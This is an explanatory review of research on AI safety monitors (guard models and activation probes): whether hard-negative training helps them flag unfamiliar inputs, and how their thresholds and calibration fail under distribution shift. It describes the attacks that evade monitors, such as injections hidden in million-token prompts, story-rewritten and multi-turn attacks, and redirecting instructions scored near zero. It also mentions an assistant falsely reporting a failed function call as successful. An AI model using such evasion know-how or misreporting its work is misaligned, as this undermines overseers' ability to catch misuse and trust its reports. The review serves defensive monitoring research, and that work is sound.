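# Does hard-negative training make AI monitors better at flagging unfamiliar inputs?

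## What does it mean for a monitor to recognise an unfamiliar input?

An AI monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags whatever may be harmful. Companies run monitors alongside their deployed models because no training method yet makes a model refuse harmful requests reliably. Developers train a monitor on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and they often add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of the word "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. A monitor that reacts to the word alone will block the question.

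No training set covers everything users will send. An unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD), comes from a different distribution than the training data. Training on harmless look-alikes may or may not help a monitor with such inputs, and "help" could mean several different things.

### From a score to a flag

Most monitors are either guard models or activation probes. A guard model is a language model or text classifier that typically predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability of "unsafe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two jobs for a guard model: judging whether a user's request is unsafe, and judging whether the monitored model's reply is unsafe given the request.

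An activation probe is much smaller and never sees the text. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe reads those. The model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra cost is running the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind developed against cyber misuse. The simplest design in their comparison averages the activations x over all tokens, takes a weighted sum and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

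score = σ(w·x̄ + b), and the monitor flags the input if score > τ.

Here w and b are learned numbers, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Newer probes are more elaborate but still tiny. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the Iris Cyber Probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and produces a new score at every token.

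Developers usually choose τ by scoring a set of harmless inputs and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, the false-positive rate (FPR), lands above it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, allow an FPR of 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, compares systems set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár's group instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a hard negative. They gave hard negatives the lowest weight because they considered an occasional mistake on a look-alike acceptable.

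The same threshold can give different false-positive rates on different data. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that setting it flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in their main test, 5.73% of harmless security questions from another benchmark, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on test data. False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

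### A small example

Suppose a monitor gives five harmless inputs the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and four harmful inputs the scores 0.25, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags one of the five harmless inputs, an FPR of 20%. It also flags three of the four harmful ones, so its recall, the share it flags of all the inputs it should flag, is 75%.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The example contains 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful input scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

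Papers tend to lead with AUROC, which can mislead badly because it averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases, while a deployed monitor operates at one strict threshold. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. The sample is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but a probe with a respectable detection rate would be unlikely to miss all 38.

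A detector of unfamiliar inputs computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which should rise as an input becomes less like the training data. One measure of such a detector is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so a lower figure is better. For example, if the threshold accepts 19 of 20 familiar inputs and 4 of 10 unfamiliar ones, the FPR95 is 40%. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) follows the convention that familiar inputs are the "positives", so a false positive here is a missed unfamiliar input, whereas for a monitor it is a false alarm. In the paper's experiments, an image classifier's own confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.909, but its FPR95 was still 51%.

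A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match the actual probability of harm, so that about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are harmful, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts inputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its actual share of harmful inputs, weighted by bin size. If the nine inputs above are split into two bins at 0.5, the lower five average 0.18 and one in five is harmful, while the upper four average 0.76 and three in four are harmful. The error is under 0.02. Halving all nine scores and the threshold leaves FPR, recall and AUROC unchanged, but the upper four inputs then average 0.38 while three in four are still harmful.

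So a monitor can rank inputs well and still give poor probabilities. Lek and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, and 0.088 for their own. Even a low calibration error can mislead when attacks are rare. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, on documents with harmful instructions planted in some of them. The pooled calibration error was 0.06, low enough to pass most audits. On the attacks alone it was 0.91, because the detector gave most of them scores near zero. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so the pooled error mostly reflected the harmless ones.

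### Three abilities

For flagging, a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs if some number it computes reliably differs between unfamiliar and familiar inputs. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or detection for short. It differs from generalisation, which means labelling unfamiliar inputs correctly, and from calibration under shift, which means giving them probabilities that match the observed frequencies.

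Feng and colleagues distinguish classification, where a guard model judges whether an input is safe, from detection, where an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges whether it is familiar. In one of their test cases, an assistant claims that a failed function call succeeded. The guard model can be wrong about the safety of this input while the detector is right about its familiarity. Detection can also succeed while the system as a whole is useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is excellent, but the hospital with the new scanner gets no classifications from it.

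A monitor can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly without giving them accurate probabilities or recognising that they are unfamiliar. Suppose a guard model trained on English conversations starts receiving requests in Welsh, half of them harmful. With its threshold at 0.5, it flags 48 of 50 harmful requests and 1 of 50 harmless ones, so it generalises well. But it scores the harmful requests at around 0.55, and nearly all the Welsh requests with that score are harmful, so its probabilities are far too low. Borderline English requests also score 0.55, so the score can't be used to identify the Welsh requests as unfamiliar.

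Real classifiers come close to this. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. It classified 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. Its confidence was only slightly better than chance at telling the two sources apart (AUROC 0.575). A language model trained on the film reviews separated them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987) by how poorly it predicted the text, so the text contained evidence of unfamiliarity that the classifier's confidence barely reflected.

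A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs without judging them accurately or with appropriate confidence. If users began to write in a home-made cipher, for example, its OOD score might jump on every ciphered message, flagging them all as unfamiliar. Yet its verdicts on those messages might be right half the time, each with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Image classifiers can be overconfident in the same way. Liu and colleagues show one, trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles, that was 99% confident about a photograph of a house number.

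A monitor can be well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs without separating harmful ones from harmless ones or signalling that they are unfamiliar. Suppose AI agents begin to operate factory control software, half of the resulting logs show sabotage, and the monitor scores every log 0.5. The monitor is perfectly calibrated on these logs because half of them are harmful, but its scores don't distinguish sabotage from maintenance. It also gives 0.5 to familiar requests that are ambiguous, so the score doesn't indicate that the factory logs are unfamiliar.

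That last confusion matters in practice because many detection methods treat an unsure classifier as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier can be unsure how to label a blurry picture of a cat even when the picture comes from the training distribution. It can also confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane happens to share the features it uses to tell dogs from cats.

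### Ways of being unfamiliar

Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic features, which are relevant to the correct label, and background features, which are not. In a background shift, also called a covariate shift, the style or source of the text changes but the correct label does not. For example, book reviews use much the same words of praise as film reviews, with "book" in place of "movie". A semantic shift introduces new kinds of content, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system built for booking flights.

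The classifiers in most of this literature can receive inputs that fit none of their labels, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane. A monitor's two labels, harmful and harmless, cover every input, so even a wholly new kind of harm has a correct label that the monitor could in principle give. Flagging the input as unfamiliar is therefore a fallback for when the monitor fails to generalise.

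Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a mere change of style. Some say it shouldn't, because a good model ought to cope with the change. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that it should in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a change that doesn't affect the correct diagnosis can still hide visual cues the model needs. The second view seems stronger, at least where nobody has checked the monitor on the new style. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, their guard model flagged none of them, but adding a distance-based OOD detector led to flags on 98.4%. Those extra flags may not be a failure of the detector, because a guard model that couldn't read Swahili would also have flagged none of the conversations.

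Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data, a distinction researchers draw mostly for new kinds of content. For a monitor trained on requests about hacking office computers, a request about hacking a pacemaker is near and a request about culturing a virus is far. Near inputs tend to be harder to detect because distinguishing them from the training data takes fine-grained features. Li and colleagues point out that training does not push a classifier to learn such features if they do not help it predict its original labels.

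### Two things called hard negatives

In work on monitors, a hard negative is a harmless input that resembles a harmful one and is labelled "harmless". Kramár and colleagues use requests such as one to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, which superficially resembles a request for help with an attack. They also use long conversations about security that seem to be building towards something malicious but stay harmless. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, add harmless prompts with the features of a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read) to a detector's training data. Both groups aim to reduce false alarms.

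Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses hard negatives to train models to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains an image classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" class, whose examples come from a large pool of spare images. Most of the pool is too easy for the classifier to learn much from. So before each round of training, the method scores a random sample from the pool with the current model and selects training images from it, favouring those the model does not yet score as very unfamiliar. The paper presents this as a form of hard negative mining, a technique from object detection. The selected images are near-boundary outliers, meaning that they are close to the familiar data but labelled "unfamiliar".

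Whether hard negatives make a monitor better at flagging unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which practice is used. Harmless look-alikes carry one of the monitor's two existing labels, neither of which marks an input as unfamiliar, so any improvement in detection would be a side effect. Near-boundary outliers are labelled as unfamiliar, but it is unclear whether a detector trained on one pool of outliers will catch unfamiliar inputs of other kinds. The two practices can also train opposite responses to the same example. An odd but innocent question about a security breach trains a monitor to let such questions through when it is used as a harmless look-alike, but trains a detector to stop them when it is used as a near-boundary outlier.

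## How do monitors behave when inputs differ from their training data?

Studies of how monitors handle unfamiliar inputs seem to conflict. Some activation probes trained only on invented conversations work well on real ones, while others are nearly perfect on their training data but miss almost every harmful request in a new dataset.

### An encouraging result and a discouraging one

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o invent situations and write messages about them in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles. They then removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words.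 They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, statements about mental health and conversations in which a model calls software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as a separate language model of 8 to 12 billion parameters used as a monitor, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

GPT-4o labelled the test sets, and the group discarded the cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so the test sets were cleaner than real traffic. The group had also used portions of four of the six datasets while developing the probes. On the two datasets it had held out entirely, the probes beat every other monitor except the largest on a collection of adversarial prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on the mental health data, which the group could not explain.

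*False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), reports discouraging results for probes tested on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers trained each probe to separate ordinary instructions, from Alpaca, from harmful questions in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on three datasets the probes had not seen: Dolly, which contains ordinary instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests.

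That range needs some unpacking. Each of the new datasets contains only one class, so "accuracy" on HarmBench is simply recall, and on Dolly it is one minus the false-positive rate. The drops were 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets but only 4 to 21 on Dolly. Here is the share of each dataset that the probes flagged, for two of the seven models tested:

| Model the probe reads | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
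|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the last row flagged harmless instructions far more often than harmful ones.

To find out what the probes had learned, the group used GPT-4o to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones of the same form, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions so that they no longer sounded like the original instructions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The group concluded that the probes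 had mostly learned phrasing and trigger words. When the group asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was safe, they did better, classifying at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly.

Much of this is probably due to how the group built its training data. All the harmless examples came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, so the probe could separate them just as well by any difference between the datasets, such as typical phrasing, as by harmfulness. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately varied tone, length and style within both classes, which leaves fewer such differences between the classes.

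### Which data, and which metric

*Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, also tested them on unseen datasets and found results between these two extremes. The probes were trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th, with each dataset left out in turn. The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 when the test examples came from the training datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across the left-out datasets, so the choice of test set mattered much more than the design of the probe. A paper that tests on only one or two new datasets could easily report very good or very bad results by chance.

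Training on a single dataset seems to give worse results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 for ordinary probes transferred between the safety datasets BeaverTails and ToxicChat. These figures come from different models and tests, so they only hint that variety in the training data helps. Feng and colleagues found that the recall of guard models fell on kinds of failure the models had not been trained to catch.

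A small change to the monitored model's input can recover some of the loss. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) left out one dataset at a time across 13 benchmarks and three models. They added a short instruction to the end of the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on average. The gain was larger on some datasets where the probe had been weak. On HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, AUROC rose from 81 to 91. Asking the model to classify the message using the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the categories are. David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking rather than better calibration, so a developer would still have to find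 the right threshold.

The difference between ranking and thresholds also explains part of the contrast between the two 2025 studies. McKenzie and colleagues lead with AUROC, which measures ranking. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

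Wang and colleagues report results only at a fixed threshold. Those results are bad, but they don't show how well the probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, the Gemma probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts. Its AUROC could still be about 0.90 if every HarmBench prompt scored just below the threshold and above all the unflagged Dolly prompts. This is unlikely, but consistent with the published figures. A stricter threshold would still miss every HarmBench prompt. Catching any of them would require a looser threshold, with false alarms on more than 10% of Dolly prompts.

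### Long contexts and other shifts in production

A monitor can fail when the harmful content is familiar and only its surroundings change. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on attacks inserted before, after or between whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

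A probe that averages its token scores will almost inevitably miss a short attack in a long input. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that each score +10, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that each score −1. The average is still about −1, so the attack barely changes it. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, which should help, but the one trained on short prompts still missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

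Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the probe's design was a cheaper fix. The preferred design computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks even though it had trained only on short prompts. Taking the highest result can cause false alarms, because a million tokens give many chances for a high score by accident. The preferred design kept false alarms on long harmless prompts to 1.2%. A related design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

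Other shifts were harder to handle. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, although its training data included examples of them. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor on its own, missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively. But an attack isn't necessarily hard to catch just because it is new to the monitor. The same probe missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreak techniques, none of which were in its training data.

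The group trained all these probes on hard negatives and had no version without them for comparison, so the results can't show whether hard negatives helped or hurt on the new kinds of input. They do show that a monitor trained on hard negatives can still miss nearly every attack after a shift. Simply counting tokens would have distinguished a million-token prompt from the training data, but the probes output only a score for harm.

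### Thresholds that do not carry over

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold set on curated harmless prompts keeps its false-positive rate on real traffic. They ran five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, on four open models. Four of the detectors read a model's internal workings, and the fifth measures only how unusual the text is. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, then counted false positives on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, both collected from real chatbot users.

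MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations at each layer of the model with those of stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. A simple linear probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. Chance could explain some of this, since the group set each threshold from only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK and the linear probe had also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which lowered Dolly's scores and therefore the threshold. This can't fully explain the high rates, because two of the other detectors hadn't used Dolly prompts this way and also flagged more than 5% of ToxicChat prompts with every model.

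Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to roughly 5% but lowered recall. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, the linear probe's recall fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 42% recall on any model.

Averages also hid some near-total failures. One jailbreak family, SAA, wraps a request in a template and adds a string of odd characters. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 1 of 500 attacks at the 5% threshold. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The scores for these attacks were so close together that a small change in the threshold moved almost the whole family from missed to caught.

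Biswas found similar problems with detectors of prompt injection. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and then kept it fixed. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, went on to flag 40% of harmless emails and tables. All the detectors were also bad at catching hidden instructions that redirect the model without mentioning anything harmful, such as telling it to reply in another language.

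The detectors missed attacks for two different reasons: one had its threshold set too high, and the other's scores didn't separate attacks from harmless text. When Biswas used a general language model as the detector, it missed 80.5% of these redirecting attacks while flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, meaning its scores still separated most attacks from harmless text, so a lower threshold would have caught more. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance, and it missed 99% of the attacks even after Biswas reset its threshold using the new harmless documents. A developer who sees only the miss rate can't tell which problem they have.

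### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Monitors' mistakes would be easier to manage if they became less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine guard models on twelve datasets by comparing each model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was correct. The gap between the two, called calibration error, was lowest on average for WildGuard on user prompts (14.4%) and for MD-Judge on replies (11.4%). Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The newer Qwen3Guard did no better in Lek and colleagues' tests, though those used different data.

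Calibration depended heavily on where the text came from. Llama-Guard's calibration error on prompts ranged from 9.0% on an OpenAI moderation dataset to 68.1% on HarmBench. The error on replies to jailbreaks also varied with the model that wrote them, from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. So replacing the monitored model may worsen the monitor's calibration even if users' requests stay the same.

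Calibration can fail in either direction on unfamiliar inputs, even when the monitor classifies them well. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) but a calibration error of 34.9%. Although the paper's main theme is overconfidence, most of this error must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 of the 34.9 points.

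The group also tried adjusting the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which can soften overconfident scores without changing any verdict. It reduced Llama-Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%, and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method estimates a model's bias from its response to a blank input and corrects for it. This helped most of the guard models on prompts but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%. Neither method could make a guard model better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, because each applies the same formula to every score. A familiar and an unfamiliar input with equal scores before the adjustment will still have equal scores after it.

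Biswas examined how confident three released detectors were when they missed attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across the detectors and several kinds of attack. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00.

This result is less striking than it seems because the thresholds were tiny. One detector flagged anything that scored above 0.004, so any attack it missed had to have a score implying at least 99.6% confidence that the input was harmless. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty. Such low scores are still a practical problem because a common safeguard, used by both McKenzie's and Kramár's groups, sends only inputs with middling scores to a stronger model. As Biswas points out, attacks with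 scores near zero would never be sent on.

### Whether the inputs were recognisable as unfamiliar

Nearly all these results concern wrong or badly calibrated verdicts. They don't show whether another score computed from the same text or activations would have marked the inputs as unfamiliar. When a probe misses every prompt in HarmBench, a second detector could catch the problem if the activations look nothing like the probe's training data, but not if they look ordinary.

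A few incidental findings suggest that evidence that inputs were unfamiliar was often available. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, prompts from the unseen datasets formed their own clusters. The plot is only suggestive, because they did not measure how well a detector could separate the clusters without having seen the new data.

The fifth detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison crudely measures unfamiliarity by scoring how poorly a language model predicts short stretches of the text. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models and a quarter of them on the fourth, while the linear probe caught none on any model. But many jailbreaks are written in fluent prose, and across all twelve attack families the detector's mean AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60.

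Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the original attacks from each new kind of attack, and it did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. It had an advantage over any real detector of unfamiliar inputs, because it trained on examples of the new attacks. Even with that advantage, measuring unfamiliarity would not have shown which attacks the three released detectors would miss. The jailbreak prompts were as easy to distinguish from the original attacks as the hidden instructions were, yet the detectors caught 86% to 99% of the jailbreaks and missed most of the redirecting instructions.

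Unfamiliarity can also affect a monitor's harm score unintentionally. In an early version of his experiment, Biswas trained his own injection detector on ordinary prompts and then tested it on documents. It flagged almost all of them as attacks, including the harmless ones, and he dropped it because it was detecting the change of domain instead of the injections. In a sense, the detector had detected unfamiliar inputs, but it produced only one score, so its users couldn't have told an unfamiliar document from an attack.

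## What does a hard negative teach a classifier?

Hard negatives change which harmless examples a classifier has to separate from harmful ones. Whether they also help it flag unfamiliar inputs depends on what the classifier's score measures.

### The score as a ratio

A monitor computes a raw score, or logit, before it produces a probability. A simple probe's logit is the weighted sum w·x̄ + b. A guard model's logit is its raw output for the word "unsafe" minus its raw output for "safe". Training usually minimises the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^−h) for a harmful example with logit h and log(1 + e^h) for a harmless one.

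The best possible logit follows from a short calculation. Let p(x|harmful) be how common an input x is among the harmful examples, and p(x|harmless) how common it is among the harmless ones. If the two classes are the same size, x contributes to the average loss in proportion to

p(x|harmful) · log(1 + e^−h) + p(x|harmless) · log(1 + e^h).

Raising h shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two effects balance when e^h equals p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless), so the best logit is

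h*(x) = log [ p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless) ].

*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) states that a flexible enough classifier approaches this result with enough data. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) shows that classes of unequal size only add a constant.

Suppose a question about ransomware makes up 1% of the harmful examples and 0.01% of the harmless ones. The ratio is 100, so the best logit is 4.6, a probability of 0.99. A developer then replaces a tenth of the harmless examples with hard negatives, a fifth of which are the same question asked innocently. The question now makes up about 2% of the harmless examples, so the ratio falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33. For any input not among the hard negatives, the best logit rises by only 0.1, because the other harmless examples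 are now slightly rarer.

If x never occurs in either class, both terms of the loss are zero whatever h is. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) therefore prove the formula only for inputs with nonzero probability in the training data (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*). For other inputs, the score depends on the classifier's design, its starting weights and how the pattern it fitted to the training data happens to extend to them.

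Even a perfect logit would be a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because dividing one class's density by the other's cancels out how rare the input is. A kind of text gets a logit of 0 whether it makes up one in a hundred examples of each class or one in a billion.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a probe reads two features. Feature 1 tracks harm in the training data. It is about 2 for typical harmful examples and about −2 for typical harmless ones. Feature 2 tracks commands to factory machinery, which never occur in the training data, so it is always zero there.

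Suppose training on easy negatives gives feature 1 a weight of 2, with a bias of 0. A harmless look-alike with a feature 1 value of 1 then scores 0.88, which is a false alarm. After the developer adds similar look-alikes to the training data, the weight becomes 6 and the bias becomes −9. The feature 1 value at which the score crosses 0.5 rises from 0 to 1.5.

| Input | Feature 1 | Score before | Score after |
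|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful example | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Harmless look-alike | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Typical harmless example | −2 | 0.02 | below 0.000001 |
| Request to sabotage a machine | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

Training on the hard negatives fixed the false alarm and barely hurt performance on familiar attacks. But the classifier's rating of the sabotage request, which is harmful and unfamiliar, went from borderline to almost certainly harmless. A system that sends borderline requests to a stronger model would have sent this one before the training but not after.

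Feature 2 is large for the sabotage request, but it doesn't affect either score. Each training example changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value times the error in the score. Feature 2 is always zero in training, so its weight stays at its initial value, which is zero in this example. Adding more hard negatives without machinery commands won't change that weight.

The weights are illustrative, and hard negatives need not have this effect. An unfamiliar harmful input with a value of 3 for feature 1 would have kept a score above 0.99. The sabotage request originally scored 0.5 only because it happened to fall exactly on the old boundary. But the example shows that a monitor can improve on look-alikes while becoming more confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input.

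### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cats from dogs. That task doesn't require it to learn about an aeroplane's wings, just as the probe's task doesn't require it to learn about factory commands. Hard negatives for this classifier would be dogs that look like cats. They might teach it more about ears and muzzles, but not about wings.

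Experiments by Li's group showed that a classifier's uncertainty about an input's label does not reliably indicate whether the input comes from an unfamiliar source. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified many pictures of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were often unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

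The group also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. When the score was the classifier's highest probability, the classifiers accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. With three other scores computed from the logits, the average was also over 60%. Larger models trained on more data did better but still performed poorly. On a collection chosen to contain no ImageNet categories, the smallest network accepted 83% of the images and the largest accepted 56%.

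Results on text, which is closer to what monitors read, were worse. The group used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. All four scores accepted 95% or 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, while a detector that ignored its input would accept 95%. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

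The film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested was likewise accurate, but its confidence revealed little about whether an input was familiar. The rest of the network may still hold that information. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining gives models more kinds of feature and tends to improve detection. Monitors are usually built on language models trained on text about factories, wings and nearly everything else, so their activations may well contain something like feature 2, but nothing in the training pushes the harm score to depend on it. Li and colleagues raise separate objections to distance scores, density models and training on outliers.

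One possible remedy is to train several classifiers and flag inputs on which their scores disagree. If two classifiers both score an input 0.5, both rate it as ambiguous. If one scores it 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the training data don't determine what the score should be. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty epistemic, and it seems closer to unfamiliarity.

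Li and colleagues object that this doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, every classifier in the group would settle on the same weights, so they would agree even about aeroplanes, which would be as unfamiliar as before. To illustrate this, the researchers trained the last layer of an image classifier on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of weights that fitted the data. As they added training data, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a single classifier.

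The argument assumes that enough data will determine every weight, which isn't always true. In the two-feature example, classifiers that started with different weights on feature 2 would keep them, and would still disagree about the sabotage request however much familiar data they were trained on. But many training methods would remove this disagreement by shrinking unused weights towards zero. Most features in a real network also vary at least slightly across the training data, so more data would constrain their weights. The experiment varied only the last layer, whereas separately trained networks can learn different features. Ensembles probably lose some of their value as more familiar data, including hard negatives, are added, but neither the argument nor the experiment shows that they become useless.

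### Confidence far from the data

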